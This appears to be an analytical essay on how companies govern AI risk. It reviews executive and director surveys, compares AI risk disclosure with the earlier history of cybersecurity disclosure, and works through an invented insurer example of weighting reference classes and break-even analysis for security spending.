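In a survey reported in The Conference Board's *AI Is Scaling Fast* (2026), by Andrew Jones, about 70 percent of 130 executives said that AI now appears in their company's risk inventory or heat map, a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity. This suggests that most of these companies no longer list AI under a general entry for new technology. But the executives work in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship, mostly at large American companies, so they are the people most likely to have set up such a system.

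Policies are about as common. Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, summarizes the same survey as finding that 63 percent of companies had company-wide AI principles or a framework, 52 percent had a central AI council or committee, and 12 percent had no formal coordination.

IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports a much larger survey about AI agents and AI incidents. In September 2026 the polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 senior executives at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Eighty percent said that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Of those organizations, 40 percent (32 percent of all the organizations surveyed) had changed their AI policy or framework in response.

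An "incident" could be a failed agent, exposed data, a wrong decision by an AI system or a security breach, so the 80 percent figure is a poor measure of how much harm occurred. In *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026), Nordqvist also points out that an unchanged policy doesn't mean nobody fixed the problem. Suppose one of the broker's agents closes 12 live accounts, and the head of technology removes its permission to close accounts that afternoon. The policy already required staff to limit what agents can do, so nobody rewrites it. The broker would count among the 60 percent that made no change, even though it had fixed the problem.

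Surveys seem to disagree about who is in charge of AI risk. In IBM's survey, 98 percent of executives said their organization had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26 percent had a dedicated board committee for AI. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 514 chief information security officers by IANS, a security research firm, and Artico Search, a recruiter. Between 15 and 19 percent, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for governing AI. Nine percent of companies with revenue below $10 billion had fully set up a board committee on responsible AI, compared with 21 percent of larger ones. The 21 percent is about 15 of the 73 largest companies in the sample, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 12 to 30 percent.

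These answers can all be true, because a board can accept responsibility for AI risk by adding it to its audit committee's duties while no executive has the job of managing it. IBM's respondents were also unsure who would answer for an agent's mistakes. Only 17 percent chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

Public disclosures suggest much less activity. ISS, which advises investors on shareholder votes, reviewed the disclosures of 3,048 American companies for *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026). It found that 8 percent described board oversight of AI and 9 percent acknowledged a formal AI policy. The sample includes many smaller companies that probably have less in place, but the gap between 9 percent and the Conference Board's 63 percent is so large that many companies must have principles they don't mention to investors.

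In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 directors of American public companies, 71 percent said their board should strengthen its AI skills. But only 27 percent called specialized expertise, in subjects such as AI or cybersecurity, very important when choosing a new director, while 81 percent said that about fitting the board's culture. Asked to pick up to three AI risks that most concerned them, 69 percent chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, and 44 percent chose large investments without clear returns, a worry that experience with blockchain would encourage.

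EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and reached a similar conclusion to IBM in September. It found that companies were deploying autonomous systems quickly, but their processes and controls were not keeping pace.

All these sponsors profit when readers conclude that companies need help. EY and PwC sell audits and advice, IBM sells AI technology and consulting, IANS sells security research, and Artico recruits security executives. A sponsor can encourage that conclusion without inventing numbers, because it also chooses the questions and the headline. IBM led with the 80 percent that had incidents and the 40 percent that changed policy. It could have led with the same survey's finding that 89 percent of organizations either wait or proceed only within agreed risk limits when AI is ready before governance is.

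### The gap between policy and control

The surveys agree that formal arrangements are more common than working controls:

| What companies report | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Board-level responsibility for AI risk | 98% | IBM |
| AI in the risk inventory or heat map | about 70% | The Conference Board |
| Company-wide AI principles or framework | 63% | Morrison |
| Governance designed to scale with AI agents | 37% | IBM |
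| Board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in AI governance | 37% | IBM |
| Continuous monitoring of risk from suppliers' AI | 21% | IBM |

The samples differ, so only the four IBM rows compare the same organizations.

A gap like this doesn't prove that companies are under-prepared. A company without agents doesn't need controls for them yet, and only 35 percent of IBM's respondents were running agents in production. IBM's release doesn't show how many of those were among the 37 percent who said their governance could scale, so all of the companies with agents may have had suitable governance, or none of them.

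The figures for 2027 are more informative. Seventy-five percent of the executives expected agents to have some autonomy over decisions by then, and 63 percent did not say that their governance was designed to scale with agents. These shares add up to 138 percent, so at least 38 percent of the executives are in both groups. "Some autonomy" could mean as little as an agent approving a €5 refund. But more than a third of these large organizations expect to hand over decisions within about a year without reporting governance designed for it, which is the best evidence in the surveys that companies are under-preparing for the risk from their own use of AI.

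ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* describes another IBM study, of 2,000 technology executives, in which two thirds had to take responsibility for AI systems that they could not realistically supervise. Only 11 percent said they were completely prepared for the scale at which their companies would use agents. The two-thirds figure is more worrying, because careful people rarely call themselves completely prepared.

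Whether companies spend too little or too much depends on the expected loss. In the row on financial risk, 63 percent of IBM's respondents reported no board-reviewed estimate of that loss. Even a rough estimate can help. To decide on faster patching and better monitoring, the broker's directors need only judge whether the yearly chance of an intrusion is above or below the break-even point of about 3.3 percent.

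Surveys show a clear weakness in how companies manage the risk from their suppliers' use of AI. In IBM's survey, 54 percent of executives said their governance of AI used by vendors and partners had gaps or limits, and 13 percent required independent assurance or certification. A company that checks its suppliers only once a year might go months without noticing a new AI feature in their products.

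The evidence is weakest on what organizations have done about attackers, although executives worry about them most. In the Conference Board's survey, 58 percent named cybersecurity and data breaches among the AI risks most significant to their company, compared with 33 percent for privacy. But the surveys' published questions mainly cover how a company governs its own AI. A broker with an excellent AI council might take two months to install urgent patches, while one with no AI policy might install them within a day. The first would do better in these surveys but be much easier to attack.

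### Evidence of over-preparation

Companies can also spend too much on AI risk or hold back useful projects to avoid it. The surveys include counts of delays and blocked projects but almost no figures for what these cost.

Thirty-three percent of IBM's respondents said that when AI is ready before their company's governance and compliance are, they delay deployment until governance catches up. Whether that is too cautious depends on the project. Suppose the broker's new agents would save A$300,000 a year in staff time, so that a six-month delay would cost A$150,000. If launching immediately carried a 3 percent chance of a A$2 million mistake during those six months, the delay would prevent an expected loss of A$60,000, less than half its cost. The delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of the mistake were above 7.5 percent.

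The 56 percent of respondents who press ahead within agreed limits may be making the better choice. During the six months, the broker could let its agents draft letters and fill in forms but not close accounts. It might then keep A$100,000 of the savings and avoid most of the danger. This only works if companies enforce the limits, and IBM's release doesn't show how they do so.

Zapier, which sells software for automating work, reports in *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report* that 93 percent of leaders said governance constraints stop AI projects from reaching production at least occasionally. But a company that blocked one project in three years could truthfully give that answer, and some of the blocked projects may have deserved it. Zapier's finding that 74 percent of practitioners describe governance as manual is more useful, because it suggests that slow paperwork can delay harmless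 projects as much as risky ones.

In June, IBM reported that companies that had moved beyond manual governance deployed 16 times as many AI agents as those that relied on it, and had higher operating margins. Better governance may not have caused the difference, because a company with money and skilled engineers is likely to have both automated controls and many agents. IBM also sells technology for such companies. If better governance did cause the difference, careful companies would not have to choose between safety and speed.

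Outright bans seem to be rare. BCG's 2024 survey implies that no more than about one in 20 companies had banned AI at work. Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices in 2023, after engineers had put confidential source code into ChatGPT. A company that bans the tools gives up whatever they would have saved, and the ban may not remove the risk, since employees can still put confidential material into the tools on their own phones, where the company can't see it.

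Generic disclosure takes little effort to write. In 2024 the average company wrote 2.7 sentences about AI risk, and a lawyer can adapt those from another filing in a few minutes. This mostly hurts investors, who learn nothing from it. If well-prepared and badly prepared companies are equally likely to include the same paragraph, reading it should not change an investor's opinion of either. Because 83 percent of the S&P 500 name AI as a risk, the mention alone is close to uninformative. An investor could learn more from reading who manages the risk and how.

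Some companies may be over-preparing for competition. Falling behind competitors was among the most common risks in the filings that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read closely, while 44 percent of the directors PwC surveyed worried about large AI investments without clear returns. Companies expected to spend 1.7 percent of revenue on AI in 2026, so buying AI tools mainly to keep up with rivals could be the largest form of over-preparation, but nobody has worked out how much of the spending was for that purpose.

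The surveys contain better evidence that companies prepare too little for AI risk than that they prepare too much. This is partly because most of the sponsors sell help with preparing, so they have more reason to ask which precautions companies lack than which ones companies could do without. A study without a sponsor could ask companies which AI projects they had delayed, what each would have earned, and what the delay made safer.

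### How cybersecurity disclosure developed

American companies have already gone through a similar change with cybersecurity. SEC staff issued guidance on disclosing cyber risks in 2011, and the Commission added to it in 2018. Companies wrote more about cyber risk after the guidance, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain in a review of earlier studies that researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures became more useful. Those studies repeatedly found generic language. In 2023 the SEC adopted binding rules that require companies to describe how they manage and oversee cyber risk and to report serious incidents promptly.

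The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a risk rose from 12 to 83 percent in two years, without any rule specifically about AI risk. Cybersecurity disclosure took 12 years to move from voluntary guidance to rules about what companies actually do. Concern about AI has therefore spread without the regulatory push that cybersecurity disclosure needed, although the SEC did pressure companies in another way, by repeatedly warning them about "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI.

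With both cybersecurity and AI, companies disclosed a risk before they disclosed how they controlled it. If AI follows the same course, filings will stay vague until the SEC asks for details, such as who can shut down an AI agent or how often a company tests its controls. Incident reports would help even more. In IBM's survey, 80 percent of executives said their organizations had had an AI incident, but nobody outside can check this or find out how much the incidents cost. The SEC's rules on cyber incidents provide at least a public record of serious breaches at listed companies, but there is no comparable record of failures of a company's own AI.

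S&P 500 boards have added AI expertise at the same relative pace as cybersecurity expertise, but from a tenth of the level. According to the Conference Board, cybersecurity expertise among directors rose from 15 to 27 percent between 2021 and 2025, and AI expertise from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Both grew by a factor of 1.8, and at that pace AI expertise would take about 16 years to reach cybersecurity's current level. The Conference Board's release presents such figures as shares of directors in one place and shares of companies in another. If 2.7 percent is a share of directors, about 150 of the roughly 5,500 people on S&P 500 boards have AI expertise, and at least 350 of the 500 boards have no one with it.

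A board's lack of AI specialists may matter less than it seems. Steve Odland, who heads the Conference Board, recalls when boards recruited one expert for each topic, and says the approach failed because directors have to govern together. Jones thinks a board doesn't need AI engineers but does need to know where the company uses AI, which decisions it influences and what warning signs to look for. Only 23 percent of the executives in Jones's survey considered their board highly fluent in AI, and 25 percent said it had low or no fluency. The broker's directors could ask good questions about agents even if none of them could build one.

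### Fashion, legal caution or lag

Researchers who study management fashion would expect companies to adopt AI governance in name before they change how people work, and the gap between policy and control fits that prediction. But the theory also implies that companies write policies partly to impress outsiders, so they should be advertising them. ISS found that only 9 percent of companies acknowledged having a policy. According to Morrison, companies in the Conference Board's survey put their principles into practice mainly through internal governance, staff training and system design, and less through public disclosure. These companies may be trying to impress regulators, auditors or their own staff, or they may have written the policies because they wanted people to follow them.

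In a 2024 survey by Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders, 65 percent of American investors said that companies should clearly disclose the board's role in overseeing AI (Society for Corporate Governance, 2026). If companies respond by publishing policies they already have, disclosure will rise quickly without any change in how well they control AI.

Legal caution explains the filings better. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) describes risk factors as "inherently defensive". Companies lose little by including a warning, and American law gives them some protection from lawsuits over incorrect forecasts if meaningful warnings accompanied them. Boasting about AI carries more legal risk. The SEC charged Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, with making misleading statements about its AI product, and shareholders have sued other companies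 for not warning them enough about AI. A cautious lawyer would therefore say little about AI in the Business section and add a paragraph to Risk Factors. That would produce the pattern in the Maastricht data, in which 26 percent of companies name AI only as a risk and 7 percent only as part of the business.

Legal caution can't fully explain these warnings, though, because companies have some choice about which risks to name. If they were only copying a standard warning, they should all name much the same mix of risks. In the close reading, companies in the random samples mentioned the technical limits of AI more often than the big technology companies did, and the technology companies tended to blame harms on other people's misuse of their products. Legal caution also does little to explain why a company would list AI in an internal risk inventory that investors never see.

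The gap between policy and control could also be ordinary lag rather than a sign of insincerity. A committee can write AI principles in a month, but limiting what each agent can reach may mean changing dozens of systems, some of which belong to suppliers. The IANS figures fit this explanation, since large companies, which usually have more staff and started earlier, are further ahead. Of companies with at least $10 billion in revenue, 65 percent had named a head of AI security, compared with 44 percent of those under $1 billion. At companies of the broker's size, the person who governs AI is most often the CISO, who already manages all of security.

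Regulation seems to determine how quickly organizations act in many places. In the European Union, 41 percent of IBM's respondents were speeding up their investment in governance ahead of obligations for high-risk AI systems that apply from December 2027, and another 35 percent were on schedule with compliance plans. British executives most often cited the expectations of their industry's regulator. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, 61 percent cited national AI strategies. Companies preparing for a deadline will spend money on what the rule covers, and the EU's high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A company could therefore comply in full and still be slow to patch the software that attackers exploit.

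Cautious lawyers, busy engineers and a regulator's deadline would produce the same gap between policy and control at a company whose board had never heard a blockchain pitch. Disappointment with earlier technologies might still slow spending on controls, but these surveys included no questions about it.

Later surveys could help show whether lag or fashion explains the gap between companies' policies and their controls. If the cause is lag, controls should catch up with policies. IBM could test this by asking the same organizations the same questions in September 2027, by which time most of them expect agents to be making some decisions. If the share with governance designed to scale were still close to 37 percent, lag would be a poor explanation, and the companies with only written policies would be running a risk that their own executives had predicted.

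## How to decide when the right comparison is disputed

A board has to set next year's budget before those later surveys arrive, and its members may still disagree about whether AI resembles blockchain, electricity or something faster than either. They can use several comparisons instead of settling on one, and give more weight to the closer ones.

### Weighting many cases

According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the head of a major film studio typically used one earlier film to forecast a new film's revenue, and had never used more than two. A company director who judges AI by blockchain alone is forecasting the same way. In *Deciding How to Decide*, Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) recommend collecting a sample of comparable cases, finding out how each turned out, and rating how similar each is to the decision at hand. The forecast is the average outcome, weighted by similarity.

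Lovallo and Clarke had already tested the idea with the economist Colin Camerer in *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View* (2012). In one test, staff at a private equity firm, which buys companies to sell later at a profit, forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps and milestones ahead of it. Their median forecast was about 50 percent. They then compared the investment with categories of similar ones and saw that their forecast was more than double the return on the closest category. Investors who learn this about their own deals promptly lower their forecasts, according to Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*. *The outside view* summarizes the result as a win for the outside view over a few familiar analogies, but a lower forecast isn't necessarily more accurate.

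The other test measured accuracy directly. Moviegoers with no special expertise read short descriptions of 19 films and rated how similar each was to earlier releases. The researchers predicted each film's revenue from the earlier films' revenues, weighted by similarity. On average, these predictions were twice as accurate as predictions from expert opinion and standard statistical methods. The raters had no stake in any of the films, which may have helped. But 19 films is a small sample, and no record of AI incidents compares to the long record of film revenues.

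Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts, a problem with fewer precedents. Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Accuracy rose to 46 percent when experts listed analogies and rated their similarity, and an administrator derived the forecast from their answers. It reached 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest. Working together did not make experts more accurate. A board could therefore ask its directors to rate the cases separately and have someone else derive the forecast from their ratings.

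With weights, the sample can also include loosely similar cases, because each counts for little. However, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding comparable projects with valid data as the hardest and slowest part of the method. A rough list can still be quick to make. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former American special forces officer, compiled a list of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts, with their strategies and outcomes, in little more than 36 hours to inform decisions about the war in Iraq.

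### A worked example

Directors who disagree about the right class can weight whole classes in the same way:

forecast = (*w*₁ × *b*₁) + (*w*₂ × *b*₂) + … + (*w*ₙ × *b*ₙ)

Here *w* is the weight on a class, *b* is its base rate, and the weights add up to 1.

In an invented example with invented numbers, an insurance company's directors want to know the yearly chance of a serious AI incident caused by attackers or by the company's own AI agents. They put the chance at 1 percent if AI is a fad, 5 percent if it is a slow transformation and 20 percent if it brings rapid change. These are chances of harm, not of commercial failure. On average, the directors rate AI's similarity to the three classes at 6, 6 and 3 out of 10. Dividing each rating by the total of 15 gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

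(0.4 × 1%) + (0.4 × 5%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 6.4%

If an incident costs $50 million, the expected loss is $3.2 million a year. A programme that costs $1 million a year and halves that loss saves $1.6 million a year, so it is worth buying.

The directors can reach that decision without trusting the 6.4 percent. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who used to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, recommends break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) when a benefit is hard to quantify. This is the method behind the broker's 3.3 percent. In his example, a property company needs to rent out its flats for $800 a month. If it knows that worse flats nearby rent for $900, it can go ahead without forecasting the rent.

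The insurer's programme halves a $50 million loss, so it pays for itself whenever the yearly chance of an incident is above 4 percent. If the weights on slow transformation and rapid change stay at two to one, those two classes average 10 percent. With a weight of *w* on "fad", the forecast is *w* × 1% + (1 − *w*) × 10%, which stays above 4 percent as long as *w* is below two-thirds. A director who puts 30 percent on "fad" and one who thinks AI is probably a fad, at 60 percent, should therefore both vote for the programme.

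Suppose a vendor offers a more elaborate system that also halves the loss but costs $5 million a year. It pays for itself only if the yearly chance of the loss is at least 20 percent, so even directors certain of rapid change would only expect to break even. A board that bought it because the presentation was frightening would be over-preparing.

A rule from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb at the University of Maryland gives a stricter check. In their model, the best amount to spend on security is generally no more than 37 percent of the expected loss, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026). For the insurer, that limit is about $1.2 million. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two broad sets of assumptions about how spending reduces breaches, and that mathematicians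 later extended it to many more.

The limit is stricter because it applies to the best amount to spend, while the break-even point shows only whether a programme is better than doing nothing. At a yearly chance of 4.5 percent, the $1 million programme would save about $1.1 million, but the limit would be about $830,000. So the programme would be worth having, although the model implies a smaller one would be better.

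### Where the arithmetic is fragile

Large changes in the weights would not change the insurer's decision, but changes in some of the other guesses would. If every class's yearly chance were half as high, the forecast would be 3.2 percent and the programme would lose money. It would also lose money if it removed only 30 percent of the loss, because the break-even point would rise to 6.7 percent. The directors should therefore spend less time arguing about the blockchain comparison and more time finding out how well the programme works.

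Rare, enormous losses are harder to budget for, because the budget can depend mostly on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Suppose the insurer also faces a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a $2 billion loss. That would add $10 million a year to the expected loss, about three times the rest put together. If the true chance were 0.1 percent, it would add only $2 million.

GiveWell, which recommends charities, limits how much any uncertain estimate can influence a decision, however large the number. Its *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) recommends considering a choice from several perspectives, noting which option each favours, and giving more weight to the more reliable perspectives. It argues that when a decision rests on a single chain of estimates, one missing or badly wrong number can ruin the answer. At the insurer, two classes with a combined weight of 0.6 favour the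 $1 million programme, and under this approach the guess about a $2 billion loss could not by itself justify a budget ten times larger.

In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), a reply to Sunstein, the law professor Daniel Farber argues that officials tend to make the opposite mistake of leaving unlikely disasters out of their calculations altogether. For example, they failed to anticipate that terrorists might use passenger jets as weapons, or that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. Years without a disaster strengthen this habit.

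The insurer can guard against both mistakes by keeping the $2 billion loss out of the average and asking separately whether the company could survive it. If it could not, the directors should look for the cheapest measure that would let it survive, such as a copy of all client records that attackers can't reach over the network.

The average loss also doesn't account for the chance that many companies will be hit at once. If attackers get in through a supplier that hundreds of insurers use, recovery specialists will all be busy, and each company's loss will be larger. If half of all serious incidents were of this kind and cost $100 million instead of $50 million, the average would rise to $75 million and the programme's break-even point would fall from 4 percent to about 2.7 percent. Maryland Smith Research lists spillovers to customers and supply chains among the main difficulties in security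 budgeting, and companies that count only their own losses tend to spend less than would be best for everyone.

### What to buy now and what to hold back

The directors can sort measures by their break-even points. The insurer considers two more: an annual review that removes access staff and AI agents don't need, and a team to monitor its systems around the clock. Each percentage is a share of the original expected loss.

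| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss removed | Break-even chance | Pays if AI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access review | $40,000 | 10% | 0.8% | a fad, a slow transformation or a rapid change |
| Main programme | $1 million | 50% | 4% | a slow transformation or a rapid change |
| Round-the-clock team | $1.2 million | a further 20% | 12% | a rapid change |
| Vendor's elaborate system | $5 million | 50% | 20% | nothing considered here (it only breaks even under rapid change) |

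The access review pays for itself even if AI is a fad, so the board can approve it without discussing forecasts. Other measures, such as checking that backups can be restored and confirming large payments by phone, may be worthwhile whichever comparison is right, because they cost little and also protect against ordinary fraud and staff mistakes.

At 6.4 percent, the round-the-clock team is not worth buying, because it would cost $1.2 million a year and save $640,000. But the directors can agree now on what would change their minds. Courtney and colleagues advise executives in fast-changing conditions to consider delaying an expensive decision and learning from small experiments first. They compare a pilot project to buying an option, which gives a company the right to expand later without the obligation. The insurer could do something similar by negotiating a fixed price for the team now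 and hiring it only if the risk rises.

A trigger of this kind requires weights that change with the evidence, and an early forecast of AI shows why. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated an 8 percent chance that by 2036 AI would be able to do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson used several reference classes, including ambitious technologies, inventions that transformed society and famous mathematical conjectures, and deliberately ignored progress in AI research. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) warned that the choice of classes was subjective and greatly affected the result. Forecasters who follow the research closely now expect such systems much sooner.

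In a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson showed how evidence should change the weight given to each comparison. Suppose someone in 1956 gave 20 percent weight to the view that artificial general intelligence is impossible and 80 percent to a rule that implied a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. With no success by 2020, the weight on "impossible" would have risen to 92 percent. Had the rule implied a 1 percent chance in the first year, that weight would have risen only to 29 percent. A comparison that implies bold predictions should lose weight quickly when they fail.

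The insurer can apply the same reasoning to its three classes. Suppose it exchanges incident reports with 20 similar companies and updates its weights with Bayes' rule after a year. If none of them had a serious incident, the forecast would fall from 6.4 to 2.3 percent, too low to justify the main programme. One incident would put it at 4.6 percent and two at 8.5, and either would justify the programme but not the round-the-clock team. Three would raise it to about 14 percent, enough for both. The board could therefore decide in advance to hire the team if three of the 20 companies report a serious incident within a year.

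The insurer's own experience would tell it much less. A year without an incident there would lower the forecast only to 5.9 percent.

The incident count can be misleading, however, because companies may hide incidents or fail to notice them, and three companies harmed through the same supplier are closer to one piece of evidence than three. AI models also keep improving, so last year's count may understate next year's danger. The board might reasonably add protection after one bad year but wait for two or three quiet years before removing any.

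Other triggers don't require a calculation. The board could release the money if hired testers, using AI tools that anyone can buy, get from an employee's laptop to client records without setting off an alarm. It could also require a new review whenever a supplier's agent gains the power to make payments. For each trigger, the board should specify the event, the amount, and who may spend it without further approval. Directors who think AI is a fad can accept such a rule more easily than an immediate expense because they don't expect the event to happen.

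### The charge of false precision

A critic could object that 6.4 percent looks like a measurement but comes from six guesses (three weights and three yearly probabilities). Farber makes a similar complaint about break-even analysis, whose simplicity can make its benchmarks seem much more reliable than they are. People who can't estimate a risk reliably may be no better at judging its upper and lower limits, since the same biases affect both.

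Sunstein responds to such objections by arguing that an organization will spend some specific amount whether or not anyone spells out the trade-off. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. It expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and the benefits it could price to be worth $265 million to $396 million. It went ahead because of benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child. Sunstein estimates that, on most reasonable assumptions, the costs exceeded the priced benefits by at least $200 million. Stating that gap lets people argue about whether the unpriced benefits are worth that much.

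Likewise, if the insurer's directors reject the $1 million programme "on judgement", they are acting as though the yearly chance of an incident were below 4 percent, even if none of them has thought about that number. Farber accepts that deciding whether a risk exceeds a cutoff is easier than estimating it exactly, so the directors have more reason to trust their judgement of whether the chance exceeds 4 percent than the 6.4 percent estimate.

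They can also avoid making the forecast look more exact than it is. Each director could write down weights before seeing the break-even points, so that nobody adjusts them to get a preferred answer. The minutes could then record that forecasts ranged from about 5 to 7 percent and that the programme pays for itself above 4 percent. If the forecasts fell on both sides of 4 percent, Sunstein's advice would be to identify the missing information. For the insurer, that would mostly be the number of incidents at similar companies, which it could probably collect for far less than the programme costs.
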